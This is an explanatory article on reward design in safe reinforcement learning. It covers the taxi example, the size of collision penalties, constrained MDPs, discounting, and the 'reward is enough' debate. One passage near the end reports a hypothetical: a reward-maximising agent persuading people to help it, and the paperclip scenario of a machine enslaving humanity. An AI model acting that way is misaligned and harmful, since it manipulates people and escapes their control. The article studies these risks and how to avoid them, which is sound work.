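# Reward functions that leave out safety: why a taxi trained to maximise fares may still collide

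## What the taxi example says and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, receives a number after each action it takes in its environment, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings the highest total. The rule that produces these numbers is called the reward function, and a person usually writes it. In the basic form of the method, the reward function is the only way for that person to tell the agent what they want, so anything they want but leave out of it does not directly affect what the agent learns.

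The taxi example comes from *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024). The taxi is rewarded for each passenger it brings to the destination, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on that reward "might not account for possible collisions". A quick route through a crowd and an equally quick route down an empty street earn the same reward, so training gives the taxi no reason to prefer the empty street.

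The taxi example is one sentence in the introduction to a paper on how deleting some of a neural network's connections affects its safety. The sentence before it claims, with one citation each, that learned policies are not guaranteed to avoid unsafe behaviour and that rewards often miss safety requirements.

The citation for the missing guarantee is García and Fernández (2015), *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They say that maximising long-term reward "does not necessarily avoid the rare occurrences of large negative outcomes", because an agent that maximises an average can accept a bad outcome if it is rare enough. They reproduce a small example from Heger (1994) with two policies whose average totals are 311 and 310, plus a term common to both. An agent that maximises the average picks the policy with 311, even though that policy gets only 44 in its worst case and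 the other never gets less than 310. This supports the claim about guarantees, but the reward in Heger's example fully counts the bad outcome, whereas the taxi's reward has no entry for collisions at all. A later survey, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), is closer to the taxi example because it says that training on the task reward alone lacks any guarantee of satisfying safety constraints.

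*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022) is the source cited for rewards that miss safety requirements. It is a reply to Silver and colleagues, who had argued that maximising a single number is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues answer that one number cannot represent every trade-off between several objectives and that relying on one risks unsafe behaviour. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which has to keep down travel time, energy use and the expected harm to people, animals and property. They accept that a designer can add a harm term to a weighted sum, but they argue that no weighted sum can represent every ranking of outcomes a designer might want, which is a much stronger claim than the taxi example needs.

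Gross and Spieker use the taxi that ignores collisions as an illustration and don't test it. They do run experiments on a taxi, but these compute the probabilities that it completes two jobs, that it runs out of fuel, and that it picks up a passenger and then visits a petrol station. Collisions come up only in a separate grid called Avoidance, where the agent has to dodge moving obstacles.

### The taxi grid and its walls

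The taxi task goes back to Dietterich (2008), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, whose journal version appeared in 2000. He needed a small task with natural subtasks (fetch the passenger, deliver the passenger) to show how an agent can learn in pieces. The world is a five-by-five grid with some walls and four marked locations (red, green, blue and yellow). The taxi starts on a random square, and a passenger waits at one of the locations and wants to go to one of them. The episode ends when the taxi sets the passenger down there. The taxi has six actions, which are a move in each of the four compass directions, a pickup and a putdown.

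Dietterich's reward is −1 for each action, an additional +20 for a delivery, and −10 for a pickup or putdown in the wrong place. A trip that takes twelve actions therefore gives a total reward of 20 − 12 = 8. Most people now use the Farama Foundation's version, *Taxi*, which is part of the Gymnasium software library. It keeps the same three numbers but applies the −1 only to steps that trigger no other reward, so the same trip gives 20 − 11 = 9.

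In both versions, a taxi that drives into a wall stays where it is and receives the usual −1. Adding one bump to the twelve-action trip lowers the total reward from 8 to 7 in one version and from 9 to 8 in the other, just as a harmless wasted step would. The penalty for trying to drop the passenger off at the wrong place is ten times as large.

The policy with the highest total reward never drives into a wall on purpose, because a bump wastes a step, but that reason can disappear when conditions change. In Gymnasium's optional rain setting, which the Farama Foundation added in version 1.2.0 to match Dietterich's paper, the taxi moves in its intended direction with probability 80% and slips left or right with probability 10% each. Suppose the passenger's destination lies straight ahead. A slip into an open square wastes about two steps, one for the lost move and one to get back in line. If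 a slip into a wall works like any other blocked move, it wastes only one, so the taxi does slightly better by driving alongside walls, where it will hit them more often.

CSuite's *Taxi*, a variant in which a new passenger appears after each delivery, has the reward closest to the one in Gross and Spieker's sentence. It gives +20 per delivery, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, and 0 for everything else. A taxi that hits a barrier stays in its square and receives no penalty, so it loses only the time it could have spent reaching the next fare.

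None of these grids contains another car or a pedestrian, and neither does the taxi environment that Gross and Spieker used. That environment comes from *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software tool for checking learned policies. Its taxi must carry customers to their destinations without running out of fuel, which is the hazard it models. The environment would have to include collisions with people before anyone could ask whether the reward accounts for them.

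### Terms and notation

A handful of standard terms are needed to say more exactly what a reward can and cannot do.

- A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the mathematical model of the task: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. In the taxi grid a state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's whereabouts and the destination, which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.
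- A *policy* assigns an action to each state, for example "move north" when the taxi is empty and the passenger waits two squares up.
- The *return* is the total reward of one episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and training tries to raise its expected value.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: at 0.9, a fare of +20 that lies ten steps ahead is worth about 7 now.
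- A *cost signal* is a second number that records unsafe events separately from the reward, say 1 when the taxi hits something and 0 otherwise.
- A *constrained MDP* asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays under a limit, for instance the most profitable taxi that averages no more than one collision per hundred trips.

Safety requirements often set a limit on a probability. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives two examples for a robot, written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language, and both also apply to the taxi. P(eventually collision) is the probability that the taxi ever hits something, and a requirement might cap it at 0.01. P(no collision until goal) is the probability that the taxi delivers its passenger without hitting anything on the way, and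 a requirement might set a minimum of 0.99.

A taxi can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it never leaves its starting square, its P(eventually collision) is 0, the best possible value, but its P(no collision until goal) is also 0, the worst possible value. If the world continues after the delivery, a taxi could also drop off its passenger without colliding and then crash on the way back, which would satisfy the requirement about the goal but break the one about ever colliding.

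People also mean different things by "safe". *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) collects several definitions. One, from Hans and colleagues, is that agents are safe if "they never reach unsafe states", which for the taxi means that P(eventually collision) is exactly 0. Another is that recognised dangers are controlled to an acceptable level of risk, which allows a bound such as 0.01. On a road with other drivers, the second definition is probably the only usable one, since any moving taxi has some chance of being hit.

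If the only cost is a cost of 1 for a collision, which ends the episode, and later costs count in full, the expected total cost is the probability of a collision. García and Fernández describe a method by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) that uses this idea, giving error states a cost of 1 and all other states 0. So a constrained MDP can limit P(eventually collision) directly. An ordinary reward can't state the limit separately and can only penalise the collision.

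### Three versions of the claim

The idea behind the taxi example appears in at least three versions, all from papers with Dennis Gross as first author. The versions differ a lot in how much they claim.

The mildest claim accompanies the taxi example. Gross and Spieker wrote in September 2024 that rewards "often do not fully capture complex safety requirements". This claim is about the rewards people actually write, so a collection of published reward functions with missing or badly set safety terms would be evidence for it. A designer who adds a proper collision term avoids the problem.

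In 2026, Gross goes further. He writes that a reward function can penalise collisions, but it only trades them off against progress and cannot enforce a bound such as the 0.99 above. The claim about trade-offs is hard to dispute, because an agent that maximises expected return will accept a finite penalty if it gains enough income in exchange. Researchers on automated driving had treated this as a trade-off for some time. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) includes Pareto frontiers, the curves of the best available compromises, for driving policies in a scenario with one car and one pedestrian.

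If Gross uses "enforce" to mean "guarantee", he is right that a penalty alone does not enforce the bound. The figure 0.99 appears nowhere in the reward, so nothing in training checks for it, and a penalty that works in one town may fail in another with busier streets. But a high enough penalty may well produce a policy that meets the bound, so the sentence would be false in many simple cases if it meant that no penalty ever does.

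The strongest version of the claim is older than the other two. It appeared in 2022 and again in March 2024. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, state that rewards generally "lack the expressiveness to encode complex safety requirements". Read literally, this is about what any reward function could express, however skilled its designer, so a better penalty would not answer it. Only a mathematical argument can settle it, and much depends on what "complex" means. Gross gives a taxi requirement that may be closer to the intended meaning. The taxi must complete two jobs and, until it has done so, must never carry a passenger while it has fewer than 4 units of fuel.

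Plain collision avoidance does not look complex in that sense. Dietterich, who invented the taxi grid, thought it an easy case. He wrote in his introduction that rewards and penalties make it easy to formulate goals of prevention, and gave the example "don't crash into any other airplanes". This need not contradict Gross, who is talking about guaranteeing how seldom crashes happen, while Dietterich is talking about writing down a penalty for them. Still, the taxi example on its own supports the mildest version and gives little support to the other two, because its reward lacks a collision term that anyone could add.

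The strongest wording of the claim appeared first, in the 2022 COOL-MC paper, which cites Vamplew and colleagues. The March 2024 paper repeats it and adds three more citations, including Hahn and colleagues (2019) and Hasanbeig and colleagues (2020), who train agents on logical specifications. Six months later, the taxi paper uses the softer "often do not fully capture" and cites only Vamplew and colleagues. The 2026 paper says that not every such requirement can be expressed as a scalar reward, and cites COOL-MC, among others. These four papers are not independent evidence for the claim, because it rests mostly on the argument of Vamplew and colleagues and on the work on logical specifications.

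### Four different failures

If a trained taxi collides, the reward may be at fault in several ways, or not at all, and the remedies differ. The following is a working division, not an established taxonomy.

The reward function may have no safety term, as in Gross and Spieker's sentence. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) also discusses a driving reward that ignores collisions. It rewards high speed in the direction of the track, and the paper proposes adding a negative term that applies whenever the car hits something. A missing safety term does not always lead to crashes. In the standard taxi grid, hitting a wall wastes time, and this happens to keep the taxi off the walls. A designer who looked only at the finished policy could easily believe that the reward accounted for safety.

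The reward function may also include a collision penalty that is too small, so the taxi can still earn more reward by driving in a way that causes collisions. The function looks complete because collisions are on its list of terms, and the fault only becomes clear when someone works out what trade-offs the numbers imply. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for published driving rewards and finds penalties far too low to reflect the risk people would accept on a real road.

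A third possibility is that no single reward can express the requirement. An owner might want safety to come strictly first, so that no amount of fares makes up for any increase in the risk of a collision, and fares decide only between equally safe policies. Vamplew and colleagues say that a single number cannot represent this kind of strict priority, called a lexicographic ordering. If they are right about the taxi, raising the penalty will not fix the reward, and the designer needs something else, such as a constraint or a component that blocks dangerous actions.

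Finally, the reward may be adequate but the learning imperfect. The best policy under the reward would drive safely, but the agent may not have learned it because training stopped too early, it met too few dangerous situations, or its neural network generalised badly to a junction it had not seen. When Gross and colleagues explain why learned policies need checking, they list the shortcomings of rewards and also the difficulty of telling, at a given moment, whether an agent has trained enough. When learning is the problem, a larger penalty may help little, and more or better training might be enough.

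In a world of 500 states, one can tell these cases apart by computing the best possible policy for the reward as written and checking whether it collides more often than the requirement allows. If the best policy meets the requirement but the trained taxi does not, the fault is in the learning. If the best policy breaks the requirement, the next step is to add a collision penalty, or increase the existing one, and compute the best policy again. If no penalty, however large, produces a best policy that meets the requirement and still lets the taxi do its work, then either a single reward cannot express the requirement or no policy could meet it on those streets. Nobody can compute the best policy for a real car, and a crash report alone will rarely show which of the four failures came first.

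## How large a collision penalty must be: a taxi with two routes

The obvious repair for a reward with no safety term is to add a collision penalty, but the designer then has to choose its size. The following example, which is the author's own arithmetic and ignores discounting at first, shows what that choice depends on.

A taxi has two routes to its passenger's destination. As in Dietterich's grid, a delivery earns 20 and each step subtracts 1. The fast route takes 6 steps, and the taxi collides on it with probability $p$. The slow route takes 10 steps and has no risk of collision. A trip without a collision earns 14 on the fast route and 10 on the slow one, so a collision penalty has to outweigh the fast route's advantage of 4.

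### The smallest penalty that works

If a collision does not affect the reward, a taxi that hits someone drives on and collects its fare. The fast route then earns 14 at any value of $p$, and the taxi takes it even if a collision is certain.

Now suppose a collision at step 3 ends the trip without a fare. The taxi still receives −1 for each of the three steps, so it finishes with −3 instead of 14, a loss of 17. The fast route then earns $14 - 17p$ on average, which is more than the other route's 10 as long as the collision probability $p$ is below 4/17, or about 0.235. So even without a collision penalty, the taxi avoids the fast route if it would crash on one trip in four, but takes it if it would crash on one in five.

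How much protection this gives depends on what else the taxi would lose. If a crash also ended its shift, with another 500 still to be earned, the loss would be 517, and the taxi would take the fast route only if $p$ were below about 0.008. Ending the trip can also make a collision attractive. A trip to a destination 30 steps away yields 20 − 30 = −10, so a taxi that had to carry the passenger would do better to crash at step 3 and lose only 3.

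An explicit penalty $c$ gives the designer more control. Suppose the trip continues after a collision, as in the first case, but each collision now costs $c$. The fast route earns $14 - pc$ on average, and the taxi chooses the slow route only if

$$c > \frac{4}{p}.$$

The penalty must exceed 400, the value of 20 fares, at $p = 0.01$, and 4,000 at $p = 0.001$. A designer who reused the grid's penalty of 10 for a misplaced pickup or putdown would keep the taxi off the fast route only if $p$ were above 0.4. If a collision incurs the penalty $c$ and ends the trip unpaid, the threshold drops by only 17, to 383 at $p = 0.01$, so when collisions are rare, nearly all of the deterrence has to come from the penalty.

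The same inequality gives the collision risk that a taxi will accept at a given penalty. With $c = 500$, it will accept a risk of up to 0.008 to save four steps and up to 0.016 to save eight, so longer detours need a larger penalty.

### When the penalty is too large

A collision penalty can be too large, because few real routes are perfectly safe and a taxi can avoid every collision by staying parked. Let $p = 0.01$ again, give the slow route a collision probability of 0.0001, and let parking earn 0. The slow route now earns $10 - 0.0001c$, which is more than the fast route earns if $c$ is above about 404 and more than parking earns if $c$ is below 100,000. The taxi takes the fast route if the penalty is below this range and stays parked if it is above.

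A designer could easily choose a penalty within a range that wide, but the range narrows as the two routes become more alike. If the slow route had a collision probability of 0.008, it would earn more than the fast one only above $c = 2,000$, where both would earn less than 0. As the penalty rises, this taxi switches from speeding to parking at $c = 1,400$, and no value of $c$ makes it drive slowly. With these fares, a penalty can make the taxi choose the slow route only if that route's collision probability is less than five sevenths of the fast route's.

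The designer can also change the value of parking. In Dietterich's grid, the least penalised way for a taxi to stay put is to drive into a wall repeatedly. Each attempt carries a penalty of 1, so a long refusal to work would add up to a large penalty.

### Learning from rare collisions

So far we have taken the average earnings of each route as given. In training, the taxi has to estimate them from its trips, which is much harder when collisions are rare.

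If $p = 0.001$ and the slow route is perfectly safe, the threshold is 4,000. The designer chooses $c = 5,000$ to leave a margin. The fast route now earns 14 − 5 = 9 on average, one point less than the slow route, so the best policy is to take the slow route. But 999 out of 1,000 fast trips earn 14, and the remaining one earns −4,986. The standard deviation of a single trip is about 158. The standard error of an average over $n$ trips is $158/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 25,000 fast trips to reduce it to one point, the gap between the routes.

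A hundred trips on the fast route pass without a collision about 90% of the time, and the fast route then looks four points better than the slow one. If one trip ends in a collision, the average is −36 and the fast route looks far worse than it is. No sample of a hundred trips has an average close to the true value of 9.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) made a general version of this argument in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They give a drive that ends in an accident a total reward of $-r$, and any other drive a total between −1 and 1. If accidents happen with probability $p$, they contribute $-pr$ to the average reward. If $pr$ is tiny, the car may gain more from completing extra overtaking manoeuvres than it loses through extra accidents. They conclude that the designer must make $r$ much larger than $1/p$ to bring the accident probability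 down to $p$. Their suggested target of $p = 10^{-9}$ requires a penalty of well over a billion.

They then work out what such a penalty does to the variance of the total reward $R$, which is the average of $R^2$ minus the square of the average of $R$. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average of $R^2$. The average of $R$ cannot lie further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2,$$

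where the approximation holds for small $p$ and $r \ge 1/p$. The taxi fits this formula: 0.001 × 5,000² is 25,000, whose square root is 158. With $p = 10^{-9}$ and $r = 10^{10}$, the standard deviation would be about 316,000, in a task where an ordinary drive never scores more than 1.

The variance matters because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a policy gradient method, which makes the actions of each sampled drive more or less likely in proportion to the drive's total reward. Thousands of uneventful drives each change the policy a little, and then a single accident changes it enormously. The usual way to reduce this variance is to subtract a typical value, called a baseline, from each total. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the baseline would then be just as hard to estimate, and that a learner needs $1/p$ drives on average before it sees one accident, which is a billion drives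 when $p = 10^{-9}$.

Raising the penalty widens the gap between the routes as well as increasing the variance, so the variance formula alone makes a large penalty look worse than it is. In the taxi example at $p = 0.001$, a penalty of 8,000 puts the fast route four points behind, and about 4,000 fast trips are enough to bring the standard error down to the size of that gap. A penalty of 50,000 reduces this to about 1,200 trips. The number never falls below about 1,000, which is $1/p$. Much of the difficulty at $c = 5,000$ therefore came from choosing a penalty close to the threshold, and the rest comes from the rarity of collisions, which changing the penalty does not affect.

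The figure of $1/p$ also depends on the car learning about danger only from accidents on ordinary drives. The car would have accidents sooner in a simulator that stages dangerous encounters. A reward that penalises near misses would also let it learn sooner, but the designer would then have to choose the size of that penalty.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took safety out of the reward altogether. They split the driving policy into two parts. A neural network learns "Desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way to it, take the way from it, or keep a distance from it. A planner that involves no learning then finds the path for the next second that best fits the Desires while satisfying hard constraints. For instance, the car may not leave the road or come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same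 moment. The planner rejects any path that breaks these constraints, however badly the network has learned.

The planner relies on predictions of where other vehicles will go, so the guarantee is only as good as those predictions. The paper tests the design on a double merge, where cars join a road from both sides and many want to cross over. The researchers used proprietary software and did not compare the design with other methods, and they call the result "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". The paper gives no collision rates that could show whether the split is safer than a large penalty.

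### Penalties that are provably large enough

Several groups have since argued that a finite penalty can be enough. In *ROSARL* ("reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest penalty that produces safe behaviour whatever the rest of the reward is. They call a policy safe if, from every starting point, no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state. This standard is relative, so when every route is dangerous, the least dangerous one counts as safe.

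Their formula for the reward that an agent should receive on entering an unsafe state, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

$$\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}} = \min\left\{R_{\text{MIN}},\ (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

Here $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards for a single step. $D$, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps that any policy can take to finish the task. $C$, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The penalty must be large if the task is long, because a long task offers more reward to offset a collision, or if the agent's choices barely affect the risk.

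The proof assumes that rewards are undiscounted, that every policy considered eventually finishes, and that entering an unsafe state ends the episode. It therefore covers a taxi whose trip ends when it crashes, but not one that drives on after hitting someone.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chain of four states. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, and each step carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the best policy is to go there, because the penalties then stop sooner. Without randomness, any unsafe-state penalty above 2 makes the agent go to the goal instead, and the formula gives exactly 2.

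For the two-route taxi, the formula gives a much larger penalty than necessary. Let $p = 0.01$ and let a collision end the trip. The rewards for single steps run from −1 to 19 (the fare minus the cost of the last step), the longest trip takes 10 steps, and the two policies' chances of arriving safely differ by 0.01. The formula gives −20 × 10/0.01 = −20,000, although a penalty of 383 is enough with these fares. The formula's penalty is larger partly because it has to work for every reward function with the same range, but even the least favourable of those would need a penalty of only about 12,300 in this small world.

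The 2023 theorem also includes the converse, that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe. The taxi is a counterexample, since a penalty of 1,000 already sends it down the slow route. A later version, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), corrects the claim. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works regardless of task rewards, and proves only that this penalty lies between two bounds. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists for all cases.

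In the taxi example, the formula's $C$ equals $p$, so the sufficient penalty grows as $1/p$, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it must in the rare-accident argument. The two papers disagree about whether an agent can learn from a penalty of that size.

Since $D$ and $C$ are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a shortcut in practice. The agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, where a state's value is the return it expects from there, and uses the difference as the penalty. They tested this in three settings:

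- *A grid with lava.* The agent earns 1 at the goal, loses 0.1 per step, and takes a random action a quarter of the time. Fixed penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty struck a good balance between the two, and it grew when the experimenters made the agent's movements more random.
- *A robot among hazards.* In a version of the Safety Gym simulator where a collision ends the episode with a reward of −1, the standard learning algorithm TRPO often collided. The same algorithm with the learned penalty collided far less, and also less than two methods that limit a separate cost signal. It earned lower returns than they did.
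- *A robot and a single large pillar.* Three levels of random movement made little difference to the failure rate or the returns.

Comparing TRPO with and without the learned penalty in the second setting gives good evidence that the size of a penalty matters, because the two differ in little else. But in that task the robot can avoid most collisions by steering well. Leaving out the factor $1/C$, as the shortcut does, is harmless when $C$ is close to 1. In less predictable worlds, Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow with each accident, because accidents lower the value estimates.

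If collisions are rare, that growth may never happen. In the two-route taxi example, accurate values lie between 10 and 19, and the rule sets a penalty of about 20, even with the lowest step reward included. At $p = 0.01$ this lowers the fast route's average by only 0.2, so the taxi keeps speeding. The rule would fail here unless the value estimates happened to be badly wrong. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same rule and reports that agents learn safe policies with it in complex simulated control tasks. The rule is also very convenient because it adds no settings to tune.

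Other algorithms, called Lagrangian methods, adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the agent breaks a safety limit and lowering it otherwise. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) say that these methods still need intricate reward engineering and tuning. They instead propose new value functions for problems with two objectives.

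### When no penalty is too large

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove a cleaner result for worlds without randomness. They note that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A taxi sliding towards a wall on ice, for example, has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. They call a state viable if some way of acting avoids failure forever, and they require the policy never to leave the viable states.

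The proof compares the best a doomed system can do with the worst a safe one might have to accept. Suppose a doomed system always fails within $T$ steps. It can collect rewards on the way, but it then pays the penalty, which discounting has multiplied by at least $\gamma^T$. Raising the penalty lowers the value of every doomed state and leaves the value of safe behaviour alone. Above some finite threshold, leaving the viable states is always a mistake. In the notation used here, the threshold is

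$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

$R_U$ is the highest reward for one step in a doomed state, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any viable state. $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the system viable, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any other action. The formula usually gives a larger penalty than necessary. With any penalty above the formula's value, the best policies never fail, and they all earn the highest return possible without failing.

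In an example with a simplified satellite, the penalty needed depends heavily on the rest of the reward. The satellite must not crash or drift out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If it earns 1 for being at rest at the target position and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 for being near the target height at any speed, it can collect reward while heading for a crash, and the penalty has to be 111. If the reward instead deducts for speed and fuel use, staying safe lowers the satellite's reward, and the penalty has to be 136. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to avoid, where possible, positive rewards in doomed states and negative rewards in viable ones.

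The taxi that never leaves its parking space is consistent with their result that no penalty is too large, because they require zero risk. When both routes carry some risk, only parking meets this requirement, so the taxi that parks at $c = 100,001$ is doing the right thing by that standard. Under a limit above zero, such as one collision in a hundred trips, the best policy may have to choose between routes at random.

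Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances as long as some policy can still rule out failure completely. If no policy can, they recommend a limit on risk instead. They do not settle whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy, because the network's estimates for safe and doomed states affect each other. Their theorem is about the best policy for a given reward, so the objection that a car may never learn that policy remains.

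*The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a cost limit, considers a penalty that grows without bound. If the best policy still has a finite value in the limit, its probability of breaking the constraint must be zero. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, every policy's value falls to minus infinity. This would happen to a taxi if its only two routes both carried some risk of collision, though at any finite penalty above the threshold it would still prefer the safer route.

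Many current algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its actions varied, which helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this bonus, called entropy regularisation, no finite penalty reproduces the zero-risk solution exactly, because the best policy gives every action some probability, including dangerous ones. A large enough penalty brings the policy as close to the zero-risk solution as one likes, and above a finite threshold its most likely action is safe.

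In the two-route example, with $p = 0.01$ and $c = 500$, the fast route earns 9 and the slow route 10. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the taxi still takes the fast route about 27% of the time, even though the penalty is above the threshold of 400. Raising $c$ to 1,000 reduces this to about 0.25%.

The bonus can also make an agent more cautious. Massiani and colleagues found that, in a grid with a cliff, agents with a larger bonus walked further from the edge and took longer to reach the target. Fewer actions are safe beside the cliff, so a safe agent can vary its actions less there and earns less of the bonus. A policy that always takes the agent's most likely action then tolerates some accidental missteps.

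### What discounting does to a distant penalty

With a discount factor below 1, a penalty counts for less the later it arrives. The table shows the smallest penalty that makes the two-route taxi drive slowly at $p = 0.01$. These figures are again the author's own arithmetic, with the first step undiscounted. In the middle column, the taxi receives the penalty at the moment of the collision. In the last column, it damages its brakes at step 3 but receives the penalty only when they fail at step 31, with no other rewards after the delivery.

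| Discount factor | Penalty at step 3 | Penalty at step 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 400 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 455 | 603 |
| 0.9 | 727 | about 13,900 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty at step 31 has only about 4% of its face value when the taxi chooses its route. Discounting also increases the fast route's advantage, because the fare arrives sooner, so the penalty has to overcome an advantage of about 5.9 instead of 4.

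*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates this preference for speed. Suppose the only reward is 1 for arriving safely. In a world without randomness, a policy that arrives after $N$ steps has the value $\gamma^N$ and a policy that fails has the value 0, so discounting never makes a failure better than a safe arrival, and the best policy is the quickest safe one. But when collisions happen by chance, the taxi will risk a collision to arrive sooner. At a discount factor of 0.9 it takes the fast route unless the collision probability exceeds about 34%, and at 0.99 unless it exceeds about 4%.

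The same effect appears in Massiani and colleagues' threshold through the factor $1/\gamma^T$, which grows exponentially with the time a system takes to fail once it can no longer avoid failure. In their clearest example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls off the near edge. With their settings, and a discount that cuts the weight of a reward to 37% after one unit of time, the penalty has to be about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit and about 295 if it lasts five.

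Less discounting is not always safer. In this example, when the robot looks very far ahead, the disadvantage of crossing the shelf counts for more, and the necessary penalty rises slightly again, to about 5.9. A better remedy is to penalise the earliest sign that failure has become inevitable. For the robot, this means applying the penalty when it leaves the shelf, before it hits the floor. For the taxi with damaged brakes, it would mean applying the penalty at step 3, which reduces the necessary amount from 13,900 to 727 at a discount factor of 0.9.

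Discounting can also make a policy look less safe than it is. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted value to certify a minimum probability that an agent reaches its goal without entering a forbidden state. On long tasks, this minimum can be far below the true probability. At a discount factor of 0.99, an event 500 steps away has less than 1% of its undiscounted weight, even if it is nearly certain. The paper divides the discounted value by a correction factor to restore the learning signal, but the result is no longer a certified minimum.

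One way to handle this is to tie the penalty to the discount factor, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does when training a safety filter, a component that replaces dangerous actions. The filter receives 1 for every safe step and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ on failure, so the penalty is as large as the return from an endless run of safe steps. If the filter fails after $T$ steps, its return is $(1 - 2\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which is always higher for a later failure. The paper uses this to calculate a minimum expected time to failure from the filter's value. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a value of 90 out of a possible 100 implies an average of at least 298 steps before failure. The penalty at that discount factor is only 100, which is enough for a filter rewarded only for staying safe. The two-route taxi earns fares, and it would need a penalty of at least 455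 at the same discount factor and $p = 0.01$.

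## Safety requirements that a single reward cannot express

Choosing the size of a penalty only makes sense if some reward function can describe what the taxi's owner wants. Gross and Spieker make the strongest claim to the contrary, that no reward function can express complex safety requirements. Their claim rests largely on one side of a broader dispute over whether maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence.

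### "Reward is enough" and the reply

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent in a rich world must acquire many abilities to become very good at maximising even a simple reward, so perception, memory and social intelligence need no objectives of their own. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it stored them and mislead rivals about the location. Silver and colleagues add that the most general way to build such an agent is to let it learn by trial and error. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new opening sequences in Go while receiving a reward of 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. They call the step from board games to general intelligence a conjecture.

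The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about abilities, and it is compatible with very unsafe behaviour. Silver and colleagues expect intelligence to emerge under many different rewards, even one that gives +1 for each round pebble the agent collects. A taxi that became a brilliant driver by maximising fares, and knocked people down whenever that increased its fares, would fit the hypothesis. The relevant idea for the taxi is the older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that rewards can represent all goals. Silver and colleagues separate the two hypotheses in a footnote, but they lean towards the older one when they write that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. They also treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem will cover the special ones.

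Vamplew and colleagues reply that most real tasks involve conflicting objectives, so an agent with one reward must either pursue one objective or combine them all in advance. A weighted sum cannot reach some of the best compromises, and no single number can represent a strict order of priority. They also argue that methods for lists of rewards are more general than methods for a single reward, because a single reward is a list with one entry.

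In their safety argument, they compare an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles, which might persuade people to help it or found a company, to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They also doubt that people will specify a reward correctly at the first attempt, especially as the engineers of a self-driving car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers. If the car keeps its estimates of travel time and harm separate, other people can later change the balance between them without retraining it, and after an accident they can find out which trade-off it made. The car might also recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and leave the decision to a person.

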